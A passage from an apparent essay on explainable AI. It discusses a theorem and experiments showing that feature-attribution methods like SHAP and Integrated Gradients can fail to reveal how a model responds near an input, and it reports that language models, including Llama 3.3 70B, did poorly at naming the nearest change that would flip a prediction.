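Income gets the whole difference between the two scores, so banks A and B have the same attribution, even though a small raise would improve the score at A and lower it at B. At bank C the attribution is 0, but an income of 50 would have led to approval. The attribution can also change while the answer to the flip question stays the same, as when we move the baseline for bank A to an income of 100, where the score is 50, and the attribution goes from −20 to −60.

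The main theorem extends this to any two ways in which a model might respond to a feature near the input. For both of them, and for any attribution one likes, there are models that behave in that way near the input and receive that attribution. The proof changes the model only outside the neighbourhood, between the input and the baseline. It follows that for any rule for reading the attributions,

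specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity here is the rule's lowest chance of detecting a certain behaviour across all models that have it, and specificity is its lowest chance of not reporting that behaviour across all models that lack it. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes inputs outside the neighbourhood and that the models are highly flexible, as neural networks are. It doesn't apply to linear models, where attributions do show how the output responds to each feature. For very small changes, the model's slope at the input reliably shows how the prediction would change, and it doesn't depend on a baseline.

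A guarantee about the least favourable model might matter little if such models were rare, so the paper also includes experiments. The researchers trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They then used the attributions to predict whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input did much better on some of the tabular data but not on images.

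These mistakes can matter outside the laboratory. The paper cites a study of clinical trials whose authors concluded that criteria for admitting patients had no effect on a measure of survival if their SHAP values were close to zero. Bank C shows why a SHAP value close to zero doesn't imply this in general.

### Correct answers and explanations

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, point out that there is usually no agreed standard for whether an explanation of a machine learning system is correct. They propose trusting explanations more when several methods agree and each method gives consistent results in related cases. Agreement alone isn't enough, because all the methods could be wrong in the same way. For instance, SHAP and Integrated Gradients would both give a share of −20 at bank A and bank B, and neither would show that approval starts at different incomes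 at the two banks.

An answer to the flip question is correct if it matches how F classifies the inputs. Schuster and Boge worry that explanations based on a system's outputs may miss how it really works inside, but someone who wants to know which inputs would get a different prediction is asking about outputs. If a verification program has proved that a flip is the nearest one, nothing the proof left out about the network's internals can make that answer wrong.

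A correct answer may not explain the prediction. A program that stored all 1,600 predictions about house prices could name a nearest flip every time, and would get a perfect score on the test that the seven language models did so badly on. Those who think the boundary itself needs explaining would still want to know why it lies where it does, and van Fraassen's followers could still say that whether the program's answers explain anything depends on the context. The test can't settle these disputes, because it only compares predictions and distances.

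When Llama 3.3 70B had to name the smallest change that would alter its prediction about a house, about 90% of its revisions left the prediction the same. Those answers were wrong about which houses would have received a different prediction, whatever someone wanted to use them for. This result counts against the idea that an answer could be adequate wherever the classifier's decision boundary lies.
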